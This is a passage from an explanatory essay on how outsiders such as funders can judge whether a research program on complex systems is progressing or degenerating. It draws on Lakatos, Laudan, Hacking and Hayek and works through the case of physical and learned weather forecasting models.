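# Judging whether a research program on complex systems is progressing or degenerating

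## What it means for a research program to progress or degenerate

A research program is a series of theories and methods that share basic assumptions and develop over time. Newtonian astronomy was one, and so are most of the fields that governments, foundations and companies now fund. The people who make funding decisions are usually outsiders. They see a field whose members publish steadily and are confident, and they have to judge whether it is making progress.

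Researchers' confidence and the volume of their publications are poor guides to whether a research program is progressing. The Hungarian-born philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) spent much of his career working out what should replace them. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk that sums up his position, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that many people have been totally committed to absurd beliefs, while Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance, although his theory seemed to require it. A large literature proves no more than strong belief does. Seventeenth-century books on witchcraft are full of careful observations, sworn evidence and even experiments.

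Outsiders' doubts are no better as evidence. A recent example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside the neural networks behind current AI. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) described a field with very fast technical innovation and a growing number of successes, whose members are nonetheless used to reactions ranging from skepticism to dismissal. Both camps may be sincere. Lakatos proposed setting aside how anyone feels about a program and looking at what its members predicted, what happened, and what they changed afterwards.

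### Why one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory

Scientists do not drop a theory as soon as a prediction fails, and Lakatos thought they were right not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of the standard examples. Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to move slightly against the more distant ones over the year, as the Earth circles the Sun, but for nearly three centuries nobody could see them do it. The shift is so small that no telescope could detect it until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

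There is a logical reason for this patience. A general theory predicts almost nothing by itself. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not tell anyone where to find Mars tonight. For that an astronomer also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and some account of what the atmosphere and the telescope do to light. Write C for the general theory, B for these auxiliary assumptions and O for the observation they jointly predict. The test then runs as follows:

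1. If C and B are both true, then O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. So C and B are not both true.

The conclusion leaves open whether C or B is at fault. (The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had made this point well before Lakatos.)

Lakatos described how the members of a research program choose which assumptions to change when a prediction fails. The **hard core** is the set of assumptions they do not give up. In Newton's program, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The **protective belt** is the set of auxiliary hypotheses that members change to keep the hard core intact. The **negative heuristic** is the rule against blaming the hard core for a failed prediction. The **positive heuristic** is a rough, partly unwritten plan for developing the protective belt.

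Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, illustrated the negative heuristic with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian astronomer keeps the theory and suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first one, calculates its mass and orbit, and asks for a bigger telescope to look for it. When no planet turns up, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, works out where the cloud must be, and sends a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer can suggest that the theory behind its instruments was wrong. At each step, Newton's theory (C) stays fixed and a new auxiliary assumption (B) replaces the old one.

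Lakatos argued that the astronomer's revisions were more than excuses because each one added something to check: a planet of a certain mass in a certain place, then a cloud with calculated properties. If the astronomer had said only that something must be disturbing the orbit, there would have been nothing to look for. If a telescope or satellite finds what the astronomer calculated, the failed prediction has led to a discovery.

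The positive heuristic explains the order of the work. Newton began with a single planet circling a fixed Sun, both treated as points. He knew this was false because his own third law requires the Sun to move too, so he let both revolve around their common center of gravity. He then went on to several planets that did not affect one another, then to solid balls in place of points, then to spinning balls, and then to the pull of the planets on each other. Few of these steps were responses to observations that didn't fit the model. He could foresee most of them from the start, and he looked closely at how well the model matched the facts only near the end. A program may therefore ignore known misfits for years and still be sound, provided its members are following a productive plan.

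This vocabulary is hard to apply to a real field. In *Imre Lakatos*, a generally sympathetic review, Allan (2016) objected that no clear rules determine what belongs to a program's hard core, and noted that Lakatos himself admitted the core could be identified only with hindsight. Someone who picks the core after seeing the results can make almost any program look either stubborn or flexible.

### Theoretical and empirical progress

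Lakatos judged programs by what their revisions produce, since protecting the core cannot separate good programs from bad ones if the members of every program do so. A program makes theoretical progress when each new version has more empirical content than the last, meaning it rules out more possible observations and so predicts something new. It makes empirical progress when some of those new predictions come true. A **progressing program** does both. In a **degenerating program**, revisions only explain results after the fact, or the novel predictions keep failing.

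Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only "intermittently". A program may therefore go through several revisions in a row whose new predictions are not confirmed and still count as progressing, as long as one is confirmed now and then, though he gave no figure for how often.

A **novel prediction** is one that rival programs do not make, about a result that was not used to build the theory. (Lakatos at first also required that the result be unknown beforehand, but later relaxed this condition.) Seeing a dropped stone fall adds no support for Newton's theory, however often someone repeats the experiment, but the return of Halley's comet added a great deal. When Newton published, the popular view was that comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had a little-known theory that they moved in straight lines. On Newton's theory, some comets travel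 in closed ellipses and must come back. Edmond Halley used observations of a short stretch of one comet's path to calculate that it would return in seventy-two years, and where in the sky it would appear. It returned after both men had died. Lakatos says Halley's timing was right to the minute, which is hard to believe, but the example does not depend on that precision, because no rival view of comets gave any reason to expect a return.

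Einstein's program is the other famous case. In his theory, gravity bends light, so the apparent distance between two stars should change when their light passes close to the Sun. Astronomers can test this by measuring the distance during an eclipse, when such stars are visible by day, and comparing it with the distance measured at night. Nobody had thought to make this comparison before Einstein's theory gave them a reason to.

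Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. It made bold early predictions that the working class would become absolutely poorer, the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialized society, socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own, and socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. All of these predictions failed, and Marxists found an explanation for every failure. They used a theory of imperialism to explain workers' rising living standards, and made other additions to explain the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the Budapest uprising of 1956 and the quarrel between Russia and China. In Lakatos's terms, the program at first made theoretical but not empirical progress, and later made neither because the additions predicted nothing new.

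Marxism is a clear example, but it gives the criterion only weak support. Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary before he turned against Marxism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific. Since he set out to get this result, getting it is not much of a test of the criterion, at least by his own standard for novel predictions.

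### What Lakatos took from Popper and Kuhn

Lakatos developed these ideas while arguing with Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper, whose department at the London School of Economics Lakatos joined in 1960, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Lakatos kept Popper's demands that a better theory rule out more and that some of the extra content survive testing. He also kept Popper's ban on rescuing a theory by shrinking what it covers. He dropped the rule that scientists must reject a refuted theory, because every theory faces known counterexamples from the start and the rule would therefore eliminate all of science. Kuhn had observed that scientists work for long periods inside a shared framework, a "paradigm", and treat results that do not fit as puzzles. Lakatos accepted this observation and even described his research program as an objective version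 of Kuhn's paradigm. But he rejected Kuhn's account of how one paradigm replaces another, which he read as a matter of "mob psychology". Kuhn thought Lakatos was mostly repeating him in other words. The difference matters in practice to outsiders, because they have no standard to apply if changes of framework depend only on the community's own convictions.

### Solving only the problems a program has made for itself

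Most accounts of Lakatos give failed or missing predictions as the sign of decline. He described a lesser-known sign in a study of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic, a set of rules for calculating how far evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap's project was mathematical and philosophical and made no predictions about the world, so Lakatos could not fault it for lacking them.

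Lakatos looked at which problems Carnap's program solved. To reach his original goal, Carnap had to deal with several smaller problems. He solved some, but the others led to further problems, and those led to more. There was always a new result to report, but the program was meant to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and it ended in technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos's *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978), an essay first published in 1968, begins by remarking that "a successful research programme bustles with activity", then warns that this activity can carry researchers away from their original problem without their noticing. In the extreme case, they solve, or try to solve, only problems that they created along the way.

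Drift of this kind is not always bad. Researchers often solve a problem they never set out to solve, and Lakatos counted the shift as progress when the new problem was more interesting than the original. This makes drift a harder sign to use than the record of predictions, because someone has to judge which problems matter more. Lakatos advised researchers to stop solving problems from time to time, go back to the original one, and see how far the work has moved from it. At least one paper, *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*, rejects his verdict on Carnap in its title.

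The warning is useful because this failure is easy to miss in a busy field. Researchers who build a tool, find faults in it, and publish a series of repairs may be moving toward their goal or only maintaining the tool. Counts of papers and citations look the same in both cases.

### A verdict of degree that can change

Lakatos placed research programs on a continuous scale, with pseudoscience at zero, and thought a program could move up and down it over time. Later writers have tried to mark points on this scale. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) adds a neutral category for programs that are neither progressing nor degenerating, with examples from fundamental physics. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proposes a numerical threshold past which a field's output becomes noise. It treats genetics as a field that escaped this condition when researchers switched from testing a few suspected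 genes at a time to scanning whole genomes. The threshold measures only how reliable a field's findings are, so it can't detect whether a field with reliable findings has run out of ideas.

The verdict also depends on rival programs. A prediction is novel only if no rival makes it too, so the same result can count for much in one decade and little in the next. As Allan restates the rule, a program can replace a rival only if it is progressing while the rival degenerates and it also explains the rival's earlier successes. It is less clear what should happen when no rival exists. Lakatos wrote in 1968 that scientists should not eliminate a theory before accepting a better one, yet he plainly thought it reasonable to abandon Marxism without a replacement.

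A degenerating program can recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades on better purification, until in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, tired of the effort, declared the idea to be without foundation. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found the mistaken assumption, which was that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of kinds of atom that differ in weight but behave alike in every chemical reaction. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a good reason to eliminate Prout's program. He thought that new programs in particular deserve lenient treatment, since they may need decades to produce their first success, and he suspected that economists had resisted Popper because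 the demand for quick refutation would have ended a young program.

With Lakatos's encouragement, his student Peter Urbach judged in 1974 that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of very large gains in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental program moved ahead of its rival. The case does not refute Lakatos's method, which allows for such reversals, but it does show that a careful verdict by the people who knew the method best was out of date within thirteen years. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued that a standard this forgiving gives no guidance on when to abandon a program.

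### Why complex systems are harder to judge

Lakatos's best examples come from the solar system, which is unusually easy to study because it has one dominant force and one body far heavier than the rest. Newton could therefore start with a single planet and add complications one at a time. Many of the fields that funders now have to judge study systems that are harder to simplify in this way.

There is no agreed definition of a complex system. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2013), in *What is a complex system*, reviewed proposed definitions and found that some of the features researchers usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that others are too vague to use. Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), gave a rough description that is still useful. He described a system of many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that even someone who knows the parts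 and the laws of their interaction cannot easily work out what the whole will do. Whether behavior changes with context also matters for judging research, so here a **complex system** means a system of many interacting parts whose overall behavior is hard to derive from the parts and changes with context.

Simon was hopeful about complex systems because he thought many are nearly decomposable, meaning that they divide into subsystems researchers can study almost separately. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the main doubt about this. When the interactions are non-linear, a small initial difference can lead to a large difference in the result, and it becomes hard to tell which subsystem caused what.

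The usual tests are weaker for complex systems. Controlled experiments are often impossible or too expensive, and without them researchers can't change one thing while holding everything else fixed. Every prediction assumes that other things are equal, and in a complex system they seldom are. Effects also depend on context, so a result that holds in one population or period may vanish in another. When it does, researchers can say that the context was different, and they may be right. In Lakatos's terms, the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions has become so large that researchers can always find something in it to blame. They can tell a good explanation of this kind from an excuse by checking whether it predicts where the effect will appear next.

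In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that natural systems are never closed and that more than one model can always produce the same results. Agreement with the data therefore confirms a model only in part, and researchers can evaluate models only relative to one another. The argument also applies to any other field in which models have many adjustable parts and the data are limited. It is a problem for anyone who treats a good fit as proof, but less of a problem for Lakatos's approach, which compares research programs with one another and gives no credit for fitting facts that were already known.

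Four fields show these difficulties in different combinations. Macroeconomics studies output, prices and employment across whole economies, and economists cannot rerun a recession under different policies. Nutrition research studies how diet affects health, and relies heavily on observing people who chose their own food and differ in many other ways. Connectomics maps the connections between a brain's nerve cells, which researchers hope will help explain what the brain does. Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally, and its "mechanistic" branch looks for the causal steps. Interpretability researchers can record and alter every part of the network, but they still struggle to say what the parts are doing.

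## What to write down before judging: assumptions, rivals and purpose

Because it is so easy to pick a program's hard core to suit the results, the first step is to write it down before looking at them. One page is enough, with four entries:

1. The hard core.
2. The auxiliary hypotheses in the protective belt.
3. The rival programs: other approaches to the same task, including a **baseline**, the simplest available method, which a program must beat to show that it adds something.
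4. The purpose: whether the program's members want to explain the system, predict what it will do, or intervene in it.

Each entry can change the verdict. The line between the hard core and the auxiliary hypotheses determines which changes count as defeat and which as routine repair. The core entry should record the assumptions researchers rely on, even if those assumptions are untidy. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom rested on assumptions that contradicted each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought Bohr was right to carry on with it. A judge who corrected Bohr's assumptions before writing them down would have judged a different program.

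Leaving out a rival makes a program look better than it is, because predictions that the rival also makes will pass as novel. (This is one reason to compare macroeconomic forecasts with very simple rules.)

The purpose matters because a theory can be a good answer to one problem and a mediocre answer to another. René Descartes proposed that a fluid whirls the planets around the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theory fairly rational if Descartes only wanted to explain the planets' motions in agreement with Copernicus. It is much better if he also had to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the Earth does not move, because in his theory the Earth stays still relative to the fluid around it.

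### Numerical weather prediction

Weather forecasting is a good field to try the form on, because the atmosphere is a complex system and the forecasters' record is unusually clear. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) reviewed that record in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. All three worked at forecasting centers, so they were hardly neutral, but the record doesn't depend on their opinion, because forecasters around the world compare their predictions with the actual weather every day.

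The hard core goes back to the start of the twentieth century, when Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to forecast the weather. It contains two separate assumptions. The first is that the weather is governed by the equations for the motion of a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass, the first law of thermodynamics, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. The second is that forecasting is an initial value problem, meaning that the forecaster measures the present state of the atmosphere and calculates forward from it.

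Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and moves forward in short steps. In 2015 the finest global model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a grid spacing of 16 kilometers and a step of ten minutes. If x(t) stands for the state of the atmosphere at every grid point at time t, each step has roughly this form:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [R(x(t)) + P(x(t))]

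R is the part of the physics that the grid is fine enough to represent. P covers everything too small for the grid, such as turbulence, the formation of cloud droplets, and many of the columns of rising warm air that produce showers. Forecasters can't calculate these processes directly, so they estimate their average effect from the conditions at each grid point and call the estimate a parameterization. The parameterizations are the main auxiliary hypotheses, and forecasters revise them often. Another auxiliary hypothesis is the estimate of the starting state, which forecasters get by combining about ten million observations a day with the previous short-range forecast.

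Bauer and colleagues describe a failure that shows how the protective belt works. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe. The investigators kept the laws of motion and examined the starting state. They traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to what had actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. Lakatos approved of this kind of revision because it traced the error to a particular place, and the rerun could have shown that the place made no difference.

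An obvious baseline for the rivals entry is the average weather for the time of year. One of the forecasters' standard scores measures how well predicted departures from that average match the actual ones. A score above 60% indicates a useful forecast, and one above 80% a very accurate one. Statistical methods were the other rivals in 2015, but Bauer and colleagues rated them poorly, at least for estimating a forecast's uncertainty. They held that this required an ensemble, a set of complete physical simulations that start from slightly different states.

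If the purpose is prediction, weather forecasting has clearly progressed. Forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade over some forty years, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. Each forecast was made before the weather it predicted, so nobody could have used the outcome to build the model.

The hard core's share of the credit is less clear. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, so each extra day of skill came with roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. Observations also improved, especially those from satellites. Bauer and colleagues concede that the contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the others. The record shows that the combination worked, but to learn whether the theory had improved, a funder would need to compare old and new models run on the same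 computer with the same observations.

The program also took a long time to produce successful forecasts. Lewis Fry Richardson's early attempt to calculate one had limited success, the first real-time computer forecasts came only in 1954, and forecasters could not solve the full set of equations until the 1970s. A reviewer in 1930 would have found a sound theory with almost no successful predictions.

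### Learned weather models

Much stronger rivals to the physical models appeared in 2023. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are neural networks trained on records of past weather. Each takes the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, and forecasters can feed the output back in to forecast further ahead. In the notation above, the step becomes x(t + Δt) = G(x(t)), where G is a function the network has learned from the records, without anyone writing in laws of physics.

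*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) reports that the earliest learned models were considerably less accurate than the physical ones. That changed within a few years. The best learned models now rival or exceed the physical models in skill several days ahead and run orders of magnitude faster, according to *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026). ECMWF put a learned model into operation on 25 February 2025 and a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) records. The German weather service's own learned global model, described in *AICON* (2026), has been in full operational use since 2 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization is supporting a large comparison of physical, learned and hybrid models to work out how forecasters should use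 each kind, as *WP-MIP* (2026) describes.

ECMWF's learned ensemble also shows that the members of a forecast ensemble do not have to be physical simulations. In 2015, Bauer and colleagues thought that estimating uncertainty took many complete physical simulations. They were still right that forecasters need an ensemble.

How learned models affect the verdict on numerical weather prediction depends on what was written down as the program's hard core. If the core is the laws of physics, a rival has caught up with the program or overtaken it, after decades in which the program gained a day of forecast skill every ten years. If the core is the other half of Abbe and Bjerknes's proposal, that a forecast is a calculation forward from the measured present, learned models belong to the same program because they keep that assumption, and replacing the equations is its most successful revision. Both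 readings fit the facts, which is a good reason to choose one before looking at the scores.

The rivals entry should also note that the two approaches are not independent. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out that most learned models train on data that physical models helped produce. The usual source is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations. The German service trained its network on data based on its own physical forecasting system. So the learned models' success is partly a success of the older program. Some researchers are trying to end this dependence. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) cites papers from May and June 2026 on forecasting without physical models, including one on forecasting from observations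 alone.

The purpose entry makes the largest difference. If the aim is to predict next week's weather, the learned models are at least as good as physical ones and take much less computing power to run. If the aim is to explain the weather, they have added much less. A meteorologist with a physical model can say which process produced a storm, switch that process off in the model, and see what happens. The designers of a learned model can show that it forecast the storm, but can't easily show how. Researchers have only recently begun to test systematically whether these models' forecasts respect the laws of physics. The study of GraphCast over Brazil suggests that such models can predict the weather and that the open question is which internal mechanisms let them do it.

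Many scientists, including Bauer and colleagues, have treated successful prediction as a sign of understanding. In weather forecasting, the two improved together for a century, but then within a few years prediction improved without a matching gain in understanding. However, *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* expects that developers will have to add physical simulations to the training data to predict a future climate unlike any on record. A funder who cares about conditions nobody has yet observed therefore still has a reason to pay for the theory.

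### Yardsticks for other purposes

Lakatos's criterion rewards prediction. Other philosophers have proposed yardsticks that fit explanation or intervention better, or that ask for less precise predictions.

Larry Laudan proposed judging theories by the problems they solve. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) says that a theory solves a problem if it and the starting conditions logically imply whatever was puzzling. The theory does not have to be true. Ptolemy's astronomy solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even though they do not circle the Earth. In the philosopher Noretta Koertge's summary of the scheme, progress is a rise in net credit. A theory gains credit for each empirical problem it solves, according to the problem's importance. It loses credit for anomalies, which are results it should explain but can't, and for conceptual problems such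 as vagueness or inconsistency.

Laudan's standard suits programs whose purpose is explanation, since solving a long-familiar puzzle earns full credit. It also avoids a difficulty in Lakatos. He and Popper preferred theories with more content, but every theory has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can say which of two theories has more unless one implies everything the other does. The problems a theory has actually solved form a finite list. Laudan also did not require a new theory to keep all of its predecessor's successes, as long as it solves more of the important problems. The learned weather models gain accuracy but lose explanations, so they could fully replace the physical program under Laudan's standard if accuracy weighs enough, but not under Lakatos's, which requires a successor to explain what its rival explained.

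The weak point of Laudan's account is how it weighs problems. Koertge (1981, *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*) imagined a neighbor who thinks that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. By Laudan's definition he has a problem, and a theory that implied the men were there would solve it. Koertge wanted an objective account of which problems deserve an answer and a stricter standard for what counts as one. Laudan replied that solutions need no separate grading, because the quality of a theory shows in its whole record. But he conceded that he had no clear criteria for telling one problem from another or for weighing them. A field could therefore raise its score by dividing one problem into ten, or by solving problems that its own methods had created, as Lakatos complained Carnap had done.

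Laudan also admitted that his model covered only deductive solutions and had no statistical version. This is a serious gap for complex systems. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain implies neither rain nor dry weather, so on a strict reading of the model it solves no problem, however well such forecasts do over a year.

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it has held up better. He thought that, given the evidence in the sixteenth century, it was unreasonable to accept Copernicus's theory but reasonable to work on it. Funders pay for pursuit, so a program may deserve a grant even if its theory is not yet well enough supported to accept.

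Ian Hacking emphasized intervention. In the early 1980s, he argued that the best reason to believe in electrons is that physicists use them as tools. They build devices that produce beams of electrons with their spins aligned, and use the beams to investigate something else. Hacking was asking whether unseen things are real, not whether research programs progress, but we can easily turn his argument into a test by asking whether researchers can use what they say they have found to bring about a result they specified beforehand.

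Successful intervention is a demanding test, because an explanation invented after the event will not make a device work. The test also remains useful when theories change, since physicists can keep using electron beams while revising their account of the electron. But it is unfair to researchers who cannot intervene in the system they study. Meteorologists who reran the 2014 forecast were intervening in a simulation, and they could not go back and change the Pacific wind. Successful intervention also does not guarantee understanding. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

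The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that scientists in some fields should promise less. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he borrowed Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for systems whose behavior depends on how the individual parts are connected, as well as on what the parts are like and how common they are. To predict particular events in such a system, a scientist would need full information about each part, not just statistics, and in an economy no one can have it. Scientists can then make only a *pattern prediction*, a prediction of the general features of the outcome.

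Hayek's example is a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody knows these things, but a spectator who knows the rules of different games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek's theory of unemployment also predicted only a pattern. He attributed unemployment to distorted relative prices and wages, but could not say what the right prices would be. The theory could still fail, for instance if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable, but admitted that they are second best.

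Researchers can use Hayek's argument to reject demands for numbers that their field cannot supply. He also warned that scientists in such fields tend to treat whatever they can measure as important, a risk for any funder who relies on indicators. But the argument is also an easy excuse for researchers whose precise predictions keep failing. Those who use it should state in advance which pattern would count against their program and which facts they would need to make more precise predictions.

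Weather forecasting suggests how to check that second point. Hayek thought the main obstacle was collecting the particular facts, and forecasters have largely overcome it for the next several days. Beyond that, small errors grow and forecasters fall back on patterns. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for unusual states of the global circulation. This doesn't directly refute Hayek. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of his method, gives his list of the sciences of complex phenomena, and meteorology is not on it. But forecasting does show that the limit depends on what researchers can measure. Interpretability researchers can record every unit in a network, so they can't use missing measurements as an excuse.

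According to the same study, Hayek regarded explanation and prediction as two sides of one coin. The learned weather models are hard to reconcile with that view, which is a reason for the form to require a choice between the two.

### Fields that look like toolkits

Some fields seem to have no hard core to write down. Their members share instruments, data or mathematical techniques, but hold different theories or none. If a field has no core, its members have no core to protect, and Lakatos's distinction doesn't apply. Interpretability can look like such a field because it has many methods for analyzing networks.

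Economics gives the objection some support. *Appraising Economic Theories*, edited by de Marchi and Blaug, applies Lakatos's method to demand theory, job search, the new classical macroeconomics, game theory and experimental economics, among others. Not all of these are theories in the same sense. Game theory is a body of mathematics that economists use for many purposes, and experimental economics is a way of collecting data. At the 1989 Capri conference that led to the volume, assessments of Lakatos's method were mostly negative.

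Economists also disagree about the core of mainstream, or neoclassical, economics. Spiro Latsis, a follower of Lakatos, argued in the 1970s that it is situational determinism, roughly that a person's circumstances leave only one rational choice. Resende and Zeidan connect it with the work of Lionel Robbins, who defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means. Ostapiuk, in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, examined Gary Becker's approach, which applied economic reasoning to subjects such as crime and the family, and listed instrumental rationality, utility maximization and equilibrium as the core.

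The choice of core affects the verdict. Ostapiuk judged Becker's approach degenerating because it is tautological. If "maximizing utility" covers anything a person might want, an economist can describe every choice that way, and no observation counts against the theory. Someone who wrote down a narrower core, with definite assumptions about what people want, would have had something to test and might have reached a different conclusion.

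This disagreement shows that a core can be hard to identify even when a program has one. People who build and use a toolkit still assume that it will reveal something or work better than the alternatives, and they can state that assumption. Experimental economists, for example, assume that people who choose between small sums in a laboratory behave enough like people in real markets for the results to carry over. That assumption would be wrong if the choices changed completely when the stakes rose.

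Learned weather forecasting is an even better case for the reply, because the models have no explicit theory of the atmosphere. Their builders bet that records of past weather contain enough regularity to forecast future weather. The first models were less accurate than the physical ones, but later models matched or beat them, so Lakatos's test yields a clear verdict even though the program's only core is a bet about a tool. The bet could still fail in a climate that differs too much from the records.

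The reply works only if the bet is specific. No possible result could count against "These methods are useful", so writing it under "hard core" adds nothing. A usable entry names the task, the baseline and the result that would count as a loss. One toolkit may support several bets, and each needs its own form, because progress and degeneration are properties of a program and not of the tools it relies on, such as a microscope. If researchers will not commit to any bet, the objection stands, and a funder would do better to treat their work as infrastructure and ask whether people in other programs use it.

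## How much a successful prediction should count

If the members of a program make definite predictions, some will probably come true, and a reviewer has to decide how much each success should count. In a 1990 paper that *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarizes, the psychologist Paul Meehl used an example about the weather to illustrate the idea that a success counts for more if it would be hard to explain without the theory. He compared three theories. One correctly predicts that it will rain sometime next April, which impresses nobody. Another picks out the five days on which it rains. A third also gives the amount of rain on each of those days, and meteorologists would have to take it very seriously.

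### What makes a prediction novel

Lakatos gave credit only for novel predictions, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about which predictions those are. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes distinguishes three main accounts. On the temporal account, which Popper and at first Lakatos favored, a result is novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Alan Musgrave proposed that a result is novel if no other available theory explains it. Elie Zahar proposed that a result is novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Philosophers now call such a result *use-novel*.

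These accounts disagree about Mercury. The shift in its orbit was known well before Einstein developed his theory, so his explanation was not a prediction in the temporal sense. But Newton's theory did not readily yield the shift, and Zahar held that Einstein had not used the shift to construct his own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the main objection to the temporal account is that it makes the strength of evidence depend on when somebody happened to learn a fact.

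Use novelty has a different problem, because it depends on what the theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how well the evidence supports the theory. Those intentions are also hard to establish. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* points out that Einstein could calculate Mercury's shift so quickly because he and Michele Besso had already done the same calculation with earlier versions of the theory. So he had Mercury in mind while he was still looking for the right equations, and it is hard to say what part it played in his search.

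John Worrall avoided most of this difficulty by looking at the theory instead of the theorist. He divides a theory into a core and a set of free parameters, whose values the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine this light through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from the pattern. The completed theory then fits the fringes, but that is no reason to believe that light is a wave, since the physicist assumed this in the calculation. Worrall says the fringes give only conditional support, meaning that they support the completed theory if something else supports its core. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, that success supports the core too.

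Some results follow from a program's core assumptions without any adjustment. If the Earth circles the Sun and periodically passes the other planets, those planets should sometimes appear to move backwards, as they do. Ptolemy's astronomers had to add a smaller circle to each planet's path and adjust it to match. This long-known motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory unconditionally and Ptolemy's only conditionally. By Worrall's test, Mercury's orbit also supports Einstein's theory unconditionally, because Einstein did not need the orbit to set any quantity in his equations, whether or not he had it in mind when he wrote them.

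Some philosophers have doubted that prediction deserves special credit. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mostly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other support, and that this support is the real reason to believe it. Patrick Maher's coin example suggests that prediction does deserve some credit. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the last toss, because someone who predicts 99 tosses correctly almost certainly has a reliable method.

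Marc Lange replied by changing the example so that the coin alternates strictly between tails and heads. The forecaster and the onlooker then seem about equally believable. Predicting early is therefore valuable only as a sign that a theory is more than an arbitrary list of facts. This sign is most useful to people who cannot tell by inspecting the theory, and funders are usually in that position.

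Reviewers can check temporal novelty from dates. To apply Musgrave's account, they have to find out what rival theories predict for the same case, which they can do if the rival models have been published. To apply Worrall's version, they list the adjustable parameters and check which data were used to set each one. The record often shows this, although it rarely shows what a theorist had in mind. This check is impractical for a model with millions of parameters, so the usual substitute is to test such a model on data that its builders kept out of the fitting.

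Preregistration makes these checks easier. Researchers who preregister a study file a dated copy of their prediction and plan of analysis before they see the data. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) argues that many findings fail to hold up because researchers let the data influence their choice of analysis, which gives them many chances to find something. It calls this problem the "garden of forking paths". Preregistration prevents most of it, and a public registry also lets reviewers see failed predictions that were never published. But preregistering a prediction does not make it riskier, since a team can predict that two quantities will be related in a system where nearly all quantities are related.

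### Severe tests

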